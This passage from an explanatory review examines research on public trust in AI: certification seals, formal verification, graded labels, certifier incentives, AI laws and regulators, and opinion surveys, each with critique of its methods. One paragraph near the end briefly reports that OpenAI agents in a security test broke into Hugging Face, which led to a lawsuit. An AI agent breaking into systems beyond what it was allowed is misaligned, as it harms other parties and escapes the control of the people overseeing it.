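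The label's effect did not differ detectably with the stakes in that experiment. It raised perceived competence by 0.77 points for the music recommender and 0.81 for MyJob, which fits the interpretation of the Swiss survey that the label works about equally well at any stakes.

The third experiment probably overstates how much a seal raises trust. All participants read that some AI systems had received a label, and the control group then read that their system had not. This may have lowered the control group's trust, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the increase due to the seal.

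People who saw the seal also rated the system's goodwill higher, agreeing more with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no auditor could establish about a piece of software. Part of the gain therefore probably reflects a good general impression of the system, and people may not have thought much about what the auditors had checked.

### Noticing and understanding a seal

In both studies, participants saw the seal next to an explanation of what it meant. Participants in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues read that a specialist foundation had awarded the seal after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from the European Commission's expert group. Such experiments show how people respond to a seal they have noticed and read about, but on a real website it may be a small picture at the bottom of the page that visitors overlook.

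Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, whose answers suggested how a seal could fail to get that far. One said they often don't read such messages: "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Another pointed to organic food, which now has so many labels that shoppers can hardly tell them apart.

People who read a seal may still misunderstand it. Of the 12 interviewees, 11 implied that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind. Nine implied the same for data protection, eight for reliability and only two for "fair user interaction". One asked what "fair" means.

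Reliability is the easiest term to misread. The Swiss criteria for it include taking steps to keep a service running without interruption, but a user of a hiring program might reasonably think that "reliable" means it picks the right candidates. One interviewee wanted a criterion such as the AI having been right 99% of the time, and some warned that a label without any measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, although 81% would prefer an AI with a label to one without.

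### Who issues the seal

Someone who can't judge a hiring program has to judge its certifier instead, which helps only if she knows something about the certifier. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, that seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in AI systems, but trust did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution.

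This is consistent with a seal transferring trust from an institution to a product. But experimenters can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and people who trust certifiers may be more inclined to trust most things, including AI.

Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted a certifier with no financial ties to the companies it checks. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked people which kinds of certifier they approved of for several uses of AI. People approved of government certifiers most, and of non-profit certifiers more than commercial ones. However, approving of government inspectors doesn't necessarily make people trust a hiring program more. A government seal might also do little to raise trust among people who distrust the government.

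Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed 16 papers on AI certification and found no consensus on who should certify. Many of the papers favour government. Supporters of commercial auditors argue that these firms already have the staff and expertise and don't profit directly from the AI they check. A few papers favour letting companies certify themselves, on the grounds that outsiders know too little and can't keep up with the technology. Self-certification is the cheapest option, but buyers who doubt a company have no more reason to believe its seal than its advertising.

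### A mathematical proof in place of a seal

Engineers can sometimes offer more than an auditor's opinion. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, explain it with a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money. The rule might be:

for every client x, if x is cautious, then the portfolio f(x) is low-risk

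Ordinary testing can only sample clients. If the program gave a risky portfolio to one cautious client in a million, a test on 10,000 random cautious clients would miss the fault 99% of the time. For a proof, engineers turn the program and the rule into logical formulas, and a solver searches for any client for whom the program would break the rule. If the solver shows that no such client can exist, the rule always holds, and if it finds one, the engineers have a specific fault to fix.

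Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group read about a robo-adviser with no further details, a second about a robo-adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, a third about a robo-adviser with proof that it considered clients' preferences, and a fourth about a certified human adviser. Participants decided how much money to hand over and rated their trust in the adviser.

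Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust or on how dependable the adviser seemed. The groups differed only in how well they thought they understood their adviser. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof, compared with €50,000, but Tausch and colleagues present this difference as descriptive only. According to their summary, participants had €10,000 to invest, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The money was also imaginary, so the amounts show only what people said they would do. The study does not establish that a proof changes investment behaviour without changing trust, although its title raises that possibility.

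The reason seals worked for MyJob but not here is uncertain. Tausch and colleagues describe the "trust tipping point", an idea from research by Adam and colleagues that a seal raises trust only if trust is low to begin with. People may be suspicious of software that screens job applicants and more comfortable with an adviser from a bank. The Swiss survey doesn't fit this idea well, because trust in the low-stakes uses was already fairly high and still rose, but that survey had no control group.

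Another possibility is that people don't know what a proof is. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants understood verification seals least but wanted them most. People may find a proof appealing and assume that it covers more than it does. The robo-adviser's proof guarantees cautious clients a portfolio that meets the engineers' definition of "low-risk", but such a portfolio can still lose money.

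Makers of image-recognition software can sometimes certify that small changes to a picture will not alter the program's answer, which gives some protection against people who tamper with pictures to fool it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, because the techniques offer less protection than the word suggests.

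### When a certified system performs badly

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of a 2026 experiment of the same name, describes how 644 people used a program that identified bacterial infestations. The program was reliable for some participants and unreliable for others, and it had a certificate only in some cases. The account is second-hand, but no other experiment addresses so directly what happens when a certified system fails.

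Before using the program, people trusted the certified version more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant about it (3.67 against 3.87). After they used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either rating, and reliability mattered most. When a certified program performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations, which lowered their trust.

The learning rule from the previous section predicts much of this. Suppose a certificate had raised the translation user's starting expectation from 80% to 90%. One error would then disappoint her more, lowering her expectation by 18 points instead of 16, but she would still expect more of the program than if it had no certificate. Each outcome, good or bad, shrinks the gap by a fifth, so a ten-point advantage falls to about one point after ten outcomes.

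When a certified system fails, people may lose more trust in it than in an uncertified one because they feel misled. OwnYourAI reports this larger loss, but the evidence is an indirect effect through disappointment, so it is uncertain whether people ended up trusting a bad certified program less than a bad uncertified one.

The certificate also made people more likely to accept correct advice from the unreliable program. OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, but there are no figures on how often people accepted wrong advice, so the certificate could have made them accept more advice whether it was right or wrong.

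In the robo-adviser study, too, learning whether their investment had succeeded changed participants' trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. A seal therefore matters most to people who have not used a system yet, or who never find out how well it works. Although its effect fades with use, a seal is still useful to a company that needs customers to sign a contract only once.

### Whether the system deserves its seal

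People can notice, understand and believe a seal on a bad system. *AI Certification*, a review of certification programmes, describes two common failures: companies display the symbol without really following the practices behind it, or the programme does not achieve its stated goals. For example, a hiring company could encrypt its data and keep its service running, as the Swiss criteria require, and still reject the best applicants.

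AI systems also change quickly, and a company may replace the model inside its product several times between audits without any change to the seal. Interviewees in the Swiss study raised a related concern when they asked for regular updates to the label itself.

An auditor who tests only the program may also miss how people use it. In interviews that OwnYourAI summarises, experts argued that certifiers of medical AI should assess doctors and the AI together. The experiments on advice support this view, since people who worked with an accurate AI often did worse than the AI alone.

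Certifiers also have their own interests, because the companies they check usually pay them. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* presents an economic model of a single certifier that sellers pay to check their products. A reputation for accuracy attracts sellers of good products, who expect to pass, but can drive away sellers of bad products, who expect to fail. The certifier can therefore profit most when its reputation is good but not too good, which gives it a reason to provide less accurate information.

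In the model, competition helps if each seller goes to only one certifier, because sellers can then take their business elsewhere, but it can make the problem worse if sellers collect several certificates. The model covers certification in general and shows only that such incentives can arise, not how often AI certifiers give in to them. Still, it suggests that people who trust an issuer because of its good name may trust it slightly too much.

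### What a seal does to systems without one

How much a seal, or the lack of one, should change people's trust depends on how strict the certifier is and how many companies apply. The table gives three invented cases, each with 100 hiring programs on sale, 60 of which deserve trust.

| | Programs with a seal that deserve trust | Programs without a seal that deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| All companies apply to a strict certifier | 50 of 54 (93%) | 10 of 46 (22%) |
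| All companies apply to a lax certifier | 57 of 87 (66%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Few companies apply to a strict certifier | 10 of 11 (91%) | 50 of 89 (56%) |

Without seals, a buyer choosing at random would get a good program 60% of the time. A strict certifier's seal should raise her trust well above that, while a lax certifier's seal should barely raise it. A missing seal is a bad sign if every company applied, but it means little if few did.

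Most experiments on seals used a fictional system and gave people no way to tell whether its certifier was strict, so we don't know whether a rise in trust was well calibrated. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, where each participant rated two systems, people found a system without a seal less competent and were less willing to use it if the other system had one.

De Almeida and colleagues attribute this drop to contrast with the labelled system. But they randomised the order of the two systems, so about half the people in the label group rated the unlabelled one before they had seen any label. Contrast cannot explain a drop among those people, yet the researchers found no significant effect of order. The real effect may be larger among people who saw the labelled system first, or something else may have caused part of the difference.

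Graded labels could make a missing seal easier to interpret, because a company with a poor product would have to show a poor grade. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label, with red, yellow and green for low, intermediate and high trustworthiness. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a grade and some without. Trust, acceptance, intention to use the products and the price people said they would pay all rose with the grade. An advertising slogan made no difference.

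People rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label. Pfeuffer calls this a bias towards the middle and concludes that the law should require graded labels. But a middling rating is a sensible guess about an unfamiliar product, and these products were imaginary, so nobody could say how trustworthy the unlabelled ones were. In a real market, the guess would be too generous if companies with bad products were the ones that avoided grading.

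Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher reacted more strongly to the grades, trusting green products more and red ones less. If the grades were accurate, this would be better calibration. But the analysis was exploratory, and Pfeuffer acknowledges that people who already gave very low ratings had little room to go lower for a red label. She assigned the grades at random and gave participants no thresholds for them. People evidently believe a grade without knowing how it was determined, so dishonest certifiers can benefit from labels as much as honest ones.

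The grades had no effect on how people rated the brands afterwards. Pfeuffer calculated that the data were about 25 times more likely if the grades had no effect than if they had one (a Bayes factor of about 25). Participants saw each logo with its grade only once, so repeated bad grades might still hurt a company.

Few of these experiments measured anything like perceived risk. Pfeuffer's earlier study of 102 people came closest. It tested a graded label for data security and privacy, and people were less anxious about products with better grades. They again rated unlabelled products similarly to those with middle grades.

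Pfeuffer's unlabelled products had no label, while the unlabelled systems in the experiment by de Almeida and colleagues came with a sentence saying that they had not received one. This may explain why only the systems in the second study seemed to lose trust. Companies rarely announce that they lack a seal, so real products without one would probably lose less trust than that experiment suggests, at least until seals are common enough for buyers to notice when one is missing.

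## Laws, regulators and public oversight

Laws apply even to companies that avoid applying for a seal because their product is poor. Many legislators hope that laws will make AI safer and increase people's trust in it. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that Article 1 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act includes the aim of promoting the uptake of "trustworthy" AI.

### How a law could raise trust

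A law could lower perceived risk by deterring companies from taking shortcuts that make harm more likely. Suppose proper testing of a hiring program costs £1 million and the fine for skipping it is £10 million. A company that cares only about money will do the tests if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If the regulator catches only one offender in 50, the fine would have to exceed £50 million to deter the company. Job applicants would benefit from the better program even if they had never heard of the law, but their trust would rise only if they knew about the law or noticed the improvement.

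A law could also lessen harm by offering redress, such as a right to complain or claim compensation. In a survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read that AI was bringing tangible benefits in routine government work trusted the government more than people who read about officials working without AI. But trust fell when the description presented the AI as hard to assess or contest, or as something the government would come to depend on. This fits the idea that people want to be able to challenge decisions, but the experiment did not include a right of appeal, and other unwelcome facts about government AI might have lowered trust just as much.

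A law can show people that someone competent is in charge. Airline passengers trust the engines because they assume that someone qualified has inspected them and could have grounded the plane.

### Trusting the system instead of the machine

Most research on trust in AI is based on a user who assesses one system, decides whether to accept the risk and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that the public can't do any of this, because people lack the expertise to assess the systems, often don't know that AI is involved, and can rarely refuse it. For example, someone whose bank uses a model to screen loans has not chosen to use AI.

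"The Sanction of Authority: Promoting Public Trust in AI" concludes that people can trust or distrust AI only as an institution, meaning the whole system of rules and enforcers, not just the companies that make it. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the paper names three conditions for such trust. People must share an understanding of the signs of good conduct, as patients understand a doctor's white coat. They must see that those who break the rules are punished, and someone must have the power to enforce the rules. For AI, this would mean standard documents that expert auditors can check, regulators who can act on the auditors' findings, and public announcements when regulators withdraw a harmful system.

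Knowles and Richards argue that people distrust AI because they see too few safeguards, not because they don't understand how it works. They expect explanations aimed at the public to erode trust by implying that everyone has to check AI for themselves, but they offer a theory and no data. Truss and colleagues found that explanatory texts raised trust, but their participants rated particular predictions, so an explanation might raise trust in one system without improving anyone's view of AI as a whole. Knowles and Richards' advice to publicise harmful AI could also backfire, since people who hear that a regulator has withdrawn a dangerous system also learn that it was in use.

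### Objections to trust by law

The best-known objections come from *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023), which focuses on AI in public services. It argues that the European Commission's original proposal for the Act treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are "acceptable". Experts make that judgement, and for many high-risk systems those experts work for the developer. Citizens may disagree with them. Trustworthiness also has to be maintained through continuing checks, so it cannot be settled before a system goes on sale.

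Laux and colleagues also note that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk go together, but that it is unclear which causes which. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, the AI Act will work only if people trust the Act. If they trust the regulator because they already find the technology acceptable, their experience of AI will matter more than the law. The two possibilities call for different policies, and there was little evidence to decide between them. Of the 33 empirical papers in their final sample, only nine measured what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and none of the nine had participants from the EU.

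A law might also raise trust without making AI more trustworthy. In a Japanese experiment that Laux and colleagues describe, people were more likely to trust a nursing-care plan made with AI's help if they read that a human was involved in the decision. They might be just as reassured if that person approved every plan without reading it. The proposal also let developers choose and pay the outside bodies that assess them, so assessors would have the same reason to be lenient as sellers of voluntary seals.

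Under the Act, high-risk systems carry the CE mark, found on many European products, to show the public that they have been assessed as meeting EU rules. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a mental shortcut that officials have to keep accurate. Like a voluntary seal, the mark can raise trust only among people who notice and understand it.

In *Regulating for trust* (2023), Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues list 16 factors that affect trust in automation and ask which of them law can influence. They expect law to have more influence when it limits the tasks that AI may perform than when it tries to make people aware of their own complacency. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of people's tendency to rely on AI too much, a duty that is hard to enforce. The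 lesson on ChatGPT in Estonian schools suggests that such awareness would achieve little even if the duty were enforced.

### When trust in a regulated system is justified

The argument so far assumes that regulators do their job. *Trust AI Regulation* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to study when they would have an incentive to. In the model, a user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. Over time, people in each role copy others who are doing better. Developers and regulators earn money only when users adopt AI.

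The table uses values from the researchers' simulations and shows each side's payoff when the user adopts the system. The developer and the regulator each start with 4. Following the rules lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and getting caught breaking them lowers it by 1.5. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, plus another 0.5 if there is someone to punish.

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does nothing |
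|---|---|---|
| Developer follows the rules | Developer 3.5, regulator 3.5 | Developer 3.5, regulator 4 |
| Developer breaks the rules | Developer 2.5, regulator 3 | Developer 4, regulator 4 |

The developer gains from complying only if the regulator enforces the rules, but the regulator is better off not enforcing them, whatever the developer does. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, developers stop complying, and heavier fines make no difference because nobody imposes them.

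Whether users should then trust AI depends on how bad unsafe systems are. If s is the share of systems that are safe, B is the benefit of a safe one and H is the harm from an unsafe one, trust pays when:

s × B > (1 − s) × H

If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, more than half of all systems must be safe for users to gain on average by trusting AI. If the harm is three times the benefit, more than three-quarters must be safe. If even unsafe AI does users more good than harm, they gain by trusting it however developers behave, so widespread adoption is not evidence that regulation works.

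Alalawi and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the government rewards a regulator for every unsafe developer it catches. If the reward is 2, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers break the rules. When fewer do, the rewards no longer cover the cost of inspections, so regulators relax and developers start cutting corners again. In simulations where unsafe AI was worse for users than no AI, rewards did not produce trust.

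In the other remedy, users know each regulator's record and avoid AI under a lax one. A regulator that does nothing now earns 0 instead of 4, while one that enforces the rules earns 3.5, so regulators gain by enforcing and developers comply. This works only if the cost of enforcement is low enough. At a cost of 5, a regulator facing law-abiding developers would lose 1 by enforcing the rules. Users would then avoid all AI, including systems that would have helped them.

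In the model, trust is therefore justified only if users are willing to withdraw it from bad regulators, and if good regulation costs regulators less than losing that trust would. This supports O'Neill's advice to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to others, and adds a reason why following it might also improve regulators' behaviour.

The model is theoretical and has not been tested against real regulators. In it, "trust" means adopting the system, which is closer to reliance. The model also conflicts with Knowles and Richards's argument, because a regulator loses nothing from public distrust if people can't refuse AI. Voters might punish a lax government, but that is a much weaker incentive than losing all income. In the model, users also know how good their regulator is, but most of the 1,001 people in a survey reported in The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI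 Act* had not heard of the law.

Later models deal with some of these gaps. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can investigate developers or regulators and so give users the information they need. *Trust or Check* (2026) defines trust as checking a system less often, and warns that AI companies may be able to shift growing risks onto their users.

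### What people tell pollsters

Most people in most polls want AI regulated. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that argues for binding rules, 62% of UK adults in 2022/3 and 72% in 2024 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). In late 2025 the institute polled 1,928 UK adults on regulation alone, and 89% said independent regulation of AI was important. The same share wanted regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

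AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports similar views among 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. They wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, strongly supported a right to complain, and wanted regulation only for high-risk AI. AlgoSoc notes that the European Commission had meanwhile announced that it was withdrawing a proposed directive that would have given people legal rights against harmful AI. *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a dev.ua news report on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, says that people in all 50 US states worry more about too little AI regulation than about too much.

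In the median of 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in spring 2025, 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not (*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. According to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*, roughly half of respondents in the same countries trusted the EU to regulate AI, and smaller shares trusted the United States or China.

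About two-thirds or more of people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted their country to regulate AI, roughly three times the share in Greece. The same AI Act covers all three countries, so the law can't account for the gap. Politics and attitudes to AI account for some of the variation. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. People who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more trusting in 19 countries. In Greece, excited people were 35 percentage points more likely than concerned people to trust their country to regulate AI.

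Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the German survey reported by The Decoder, 68% had little or no confidence that government policy would limit the harm from AI, which seems to contradict Pew's result for Germany. But someone with modest confidence could tell Pew she has "some" trust and the German pollsters she has "little". The two questions also cover different things, since she may trust officials to write sensible rules but doubt that the rules will prevent much harm.

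### Why these answers don't show that a law raises trust

People who say that laws would make them more comfortable are predicting their reaction to an imagined law, probably one that works. A real law has exceptions, delays and a regulator with a limited budget, and they may never hear of it. The UK had no general AI law when the institute ran its polls, so none of the 72% could be describing the effect of one.

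What people want is also a poor guide to what helps them. Most people who saw AI labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted them on real platforms, although the labels had not helped them judge claims. Some poll questions are hard to disagree with. In the late-2025 UK poll, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI until it is proved safe, even if that slows things down. The statement mentions a delay but nothing that respondents themselves might have to give up, such as a chatbot they use every day.

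Passing a law might draw attention to dangers. Laux and colleagues cite British research on government use of data, which warned that public engagement could lower trust if it highlighted too many hypothetical risks. Similarly, a long parliamentary debate about AI disasters may leave people more worried, even if the resulting law protects them better.

The rise from 62% to 72% is ambiguous for the same reason. People may have gained faith in regulation, or they may have become more afraid of AI, so a law would reassure them more.

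### Fear as a cause of regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, examined the relationship between perceived risk and support for regulation. They used a survey, run from May to July 2023, of 1,099 American adults recruited to match the population. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI could cause human extinction or harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. They also rated their trust in AI, companies and governments, and their support for slowing AI development or banning certain kinds of advanced AI.

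People who saw more risk in AI wanted more regulation. Among otherwise similar people with similar trust in AI, those one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans, which are large associations for this field. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the explained share of variation in support from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans. People who trusted AI more were less supportive of slowing it (by 0.18) and of bans (by 0.16).

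Bullock and colleagues also report that people with more trust in government favoured regulation, but only after adjustment for other factors, including trust in companies and in AI. That adjusted result fits the idea that trusted regulators and strong laws support each other. Without the adjustment, people who had more trust in governments in connection with AI were less supportive of slowing AI (r = −0.28) and of bans (r = −0.20). People who trust governments tend to trust companies and AI as well, and that general trust goes with less demand for rules.

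Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the survey cannot show what causes what. The answers came from a single questionnaire, and a person who is gloomy about AI may give gloomy answers throughout. Still, it is more plausible that fear leads people to want regulation than the reverse. Slowing development and banning advanced AI are also much more drastic than the inspections and safety rules that most laws contain.

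Distrust may also help to produce laws. Clement Guitton, Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and Simon Mayer compared how regulation emerged for AI, aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and self-checkout tills. They found that distrust was associated with politicisation, the stage when an issue becomes politically disputed, which commonly leads to regulation. They consider a causal link probable for AI in the EU.

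If falling trust leads countries to regulate, comparing countries could give the wrong answer about how laws affect trust. Suppose a strict law raises average trust by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but only countries where trust has fallen to 3.5 pass one, while the others stay at 4.2. A survey after the laws are in place would find average trust of 3.8 in the regulated countries and 4.2 elsewhere, and an analyst might conclude that regulation lowers trust.

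### What a proper test would need

No published experiment seems to have told a random half of its participants about a real AI law or regulator and compared their trust in AI with that of the other half. Such a study would be cheap, and adding a third group that read about a weak regulator would make it more informative, because the model by Alalawi and colleagues requires people to tell good regulators from bad ones. If trust rose equally in the two groups that read about a regulator, people would be responding to any mention of one, regardless of its quality. The researchers could then have everyone use a system that is sometimes wrong, to see whether hearing about a law makes people accept more of the system's errors.

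The results would apply only to people who know about the law. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey experiment, participants chose between imaginary medical appointments that differed in features such as whether the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, had approved the AI. According to the paper, its results assume patients know that AI is involved in their care and whether it has such features, which real patients may not know.

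Surveys before and after a law takes effect would show what people notice about it. No study seems to have made that comparison for the EU's AI Act, whose rules apply in stages. The Act's first bans and its duty on companies to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy applied from February 2025, so researchers who did not survey staff before then have no baseline for those rules. The rest of the Act may change, since Parker describes a package of changes that the EU was considering in December 2025.

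American state laws offer a cleaner test of whether regulation raises trust. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Of these measures, the audits are closest to what Knowles and Richards recommend.

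Researchers could survey people in Illinois and neighbouring Indiana before and after the audits begin. If average trust rose from 3.8 to 4.1 in Illinois and from 3.8 to 4.0 in Indiana, the extra 0.1 would be the estimated effect of the law, provided that trust would otherwise have changed equally in both states. But developers sell the same models in both states, so if the audits made the models safer, people in Indiana would benefit too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect. It would mainly measure how much the law reassured Illinois residents who had heard of it.

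In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Such events could plausibly lower trust and increase demand for laws. The lawsuit might restore some trust by showing that a government will act, or it might remind people of the break-in. No survey seems to have asked comparable samples the same questions before and after the AI incidents of 2026. High support for regulation in late 2026 would not show that the incidents had an effect, because Americans in the 2023 survey already leaned towards slowing AI, averaging 4.8 out of 7.

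Trust that falls after a shock often recovers by itself. If the incidents lowered trust from 3.8 to 3.5 and it returned to 3.7 by the spring of 2027, a comparison of December with April would show a gain of 0.2 that the new laws did not cause. Surveys in a state without such a law would help researchers avoid attributing that gain to the laws, since people there will have heard much the same news.

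## How the three approaches compare with each other and with reliability

A government that wants people to trust AI could fund inspectors or school lessons, require companies to explain their systems, or fund better systems and expect trust to follow. Most trials don't show which option works best, because each tests one approach on its own kind of system with its own questions. If a seal has an effect of d = 0.6 and an explanation has an effect of d = 0.3, the seal may have worked better, or the researchers may have put it on a system that people doubted more to begin with. A fair comparison needs the same people to judge several factors at once. The few studies that come close to this disagree about how much a system's reliability affects trust.

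### A survey of 47 countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each. A University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with some of the funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and the rest were unwilling or unsure. The share willing to trust them was 57% in emerging economies, such as India and Nigeria, and 39% in advanced ones.

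The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which fits a network of assumed causes to the links between people's answers. They drew arrows to trust from four groups of beliefs, and another arrow from trust to acceptance of AI in society, which had a strength of 0.43. Each group also had its own direct arrow to acceptance. The direct arrow from faith in laws and institutions had a strength of 0.17, so its total link with acceptance is:

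0.17 + 0.62 × 0.43 ≈ 0.44

The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for each group.

| Group of beliefs | Link with trust | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Current laws make AI safe, and institutions will use it in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| AI brings benefits | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it | 0.11 | 0.17 |
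| AI brings risks | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Roughly speaking, people with one standard deviation more faith in laws and institutions had 0.62 standard deviations more trust, if their other beliefs were the same. A government that took the table as advice would put governance far ahead of education and pay little attention to perceived risk. The model doesn't include transparency.

But the researchers chose the direction of the arrows, and the software only estimated how strong each effect would be if it existed. People who already trust AI may conclude that the companies behind it are behaving well, and a single questionnaire can't distinguish this from the reverse. It also can't rule out a common cause. The correlation between trust in AI and confidence in the institutions that develop and use it was 0.54. If a general optimism about technology had a correlation of 0.73 with each, the two would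 correlate at about 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53, even if neither affected the other.

The survey shows signs of such a common cause. Most respondents knew of no law or policy that applies to AI, yet 43% thought current laws were adequate, so many of that 43% can't have been judging the laws themselves. Income may also play a part. Among people with high incomes, 69% considered the rules sufficient, compared with 28% of people with low incomes, and 70% had some training in AI, compared with 18%. High earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI. Someone whose well-paid job has improved because of AI may give favourable answers to all of these questions.

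The four groups of beliefs accounted for 79% of the variation in trust. That is unusually high for a survey, probably because the questions about those beliefs resembled the questions about trust. The trust score included beliefs about whether AI is trustworthy, and people who agree that the law makes AI safe have already partly answered that question. The strongest factor also combines confidence in the law with confidence in companies, hospitals and universities, so its figure of 0.62 doesn't measure the effect of governance alone.

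Changes over time fit the model poorly. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the second survey, trust had fallen in most of them. The average rating of current laws stayed at 4.0, although it fell in some countries, and people's ratings of their own understanding didn't detectably change. Worry about AI grew, and the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that wider use made people more aware of AI's failures as well as its benefits. In the later survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. However, the groups that used AI most, such as the young and the trained, also trusted it most. People who already trusted AI may have used it more, while using it may have lowered some people's trust, and news about its dangers may have lowered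 everyone's.

Education looks more useful in the survey's findings about work. AI literacy was the strongest predictor of how much employees used AI and how critically they engaged with it, for example by checking its output. Lessons might therefore do more to help people match their trust to a system's reliability than to raise average trust. As with the other findings, the employees rated their own behaviour, which weakens the evidence.

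### What people value in a company they read about

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) varied the factors in an experiment instead of asking people what they believe. They described imaginary AI companies in terms of five factors with three levels each, which makes 243 possible companies. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each rated their trust in 27 of them, after 13 practice descriptions that the main analysis left out.

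Participants then chose between pairs of companies that were average except for one strength each or, in other pairs, one weakness each. The table shows how much the best level of each factor raised the grade compared with the worst, and how often people chose the company with that strength or weakness.

| Factor | Worst level | Best level | Gain in grade | Chosen for this strength | Chosen despite this weakness |
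|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanations of how its AI works | Full explanations | +1.82 | 72% | 37% |
| Benevolence | Sees no benefits for society, ignores customers' feedback | Sees benefits, uses feedback | +1.52 | 65% | 51% |
| Standards | Follows its own | Follows international ones | +0.62 | 58% | 40% |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in many complex ones | +0.14 | 38% | 64% |
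| Training data | Limited, from public sources | Limited, but designed for the task | +0.02 | 17% | 58% |

Openness and attention to feedback mattered most. Outside standards also helped, national ones almost as much as international ones (+0.47). Prissé and colleagues conclude that people care less about technical performance, probably because they assume the technology will be good enough for their needs.

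The wording alone could have produced this ranking. The worst level of reliability describes a technology that works in ordinary conditions, which is hardly a fault. The researchers deliberately defined reliability as the range of environments the technology can handle and left out failures, so no participant read about a company whose AI gives wrong answers. This also explains why people were most forgiving of poor reliability in the paired choices. In the practice descriptions, companies whose technology coped with some complex environments even received slightly lower grades (−0.14).

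Every comparison of this kind depends on how far apart the worst and best levels are. Suppose trust rises by 0.05 points for each percentage point of accuracy and by 0.5 points when an explanation is added. In an experiment that compares 95% accuracy with 97%, accuracy raises trust by 0.1 points, much less than the explanation does. In an experiment that compares 60% with 95%, accuracy raises trust by 1.75 points, much more than the explanation does.

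The two strongest factors were also the only ones whose worst levels contained "no" or "not". Participants graded 27 similar lists, so they may have looked for such words and marked the company down. They also never saw an explanation, only a promise of full explanations, so they could not tell whether the explanations were long, confusing or wrong. The gain of 1.82 therefore resembles the effect of a seal more than the effect of the bar charts in earlier experiments. It also concerns trust in the company, which may not extend to everything the company sells.

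### How much reliability matters in studies of robots and AI

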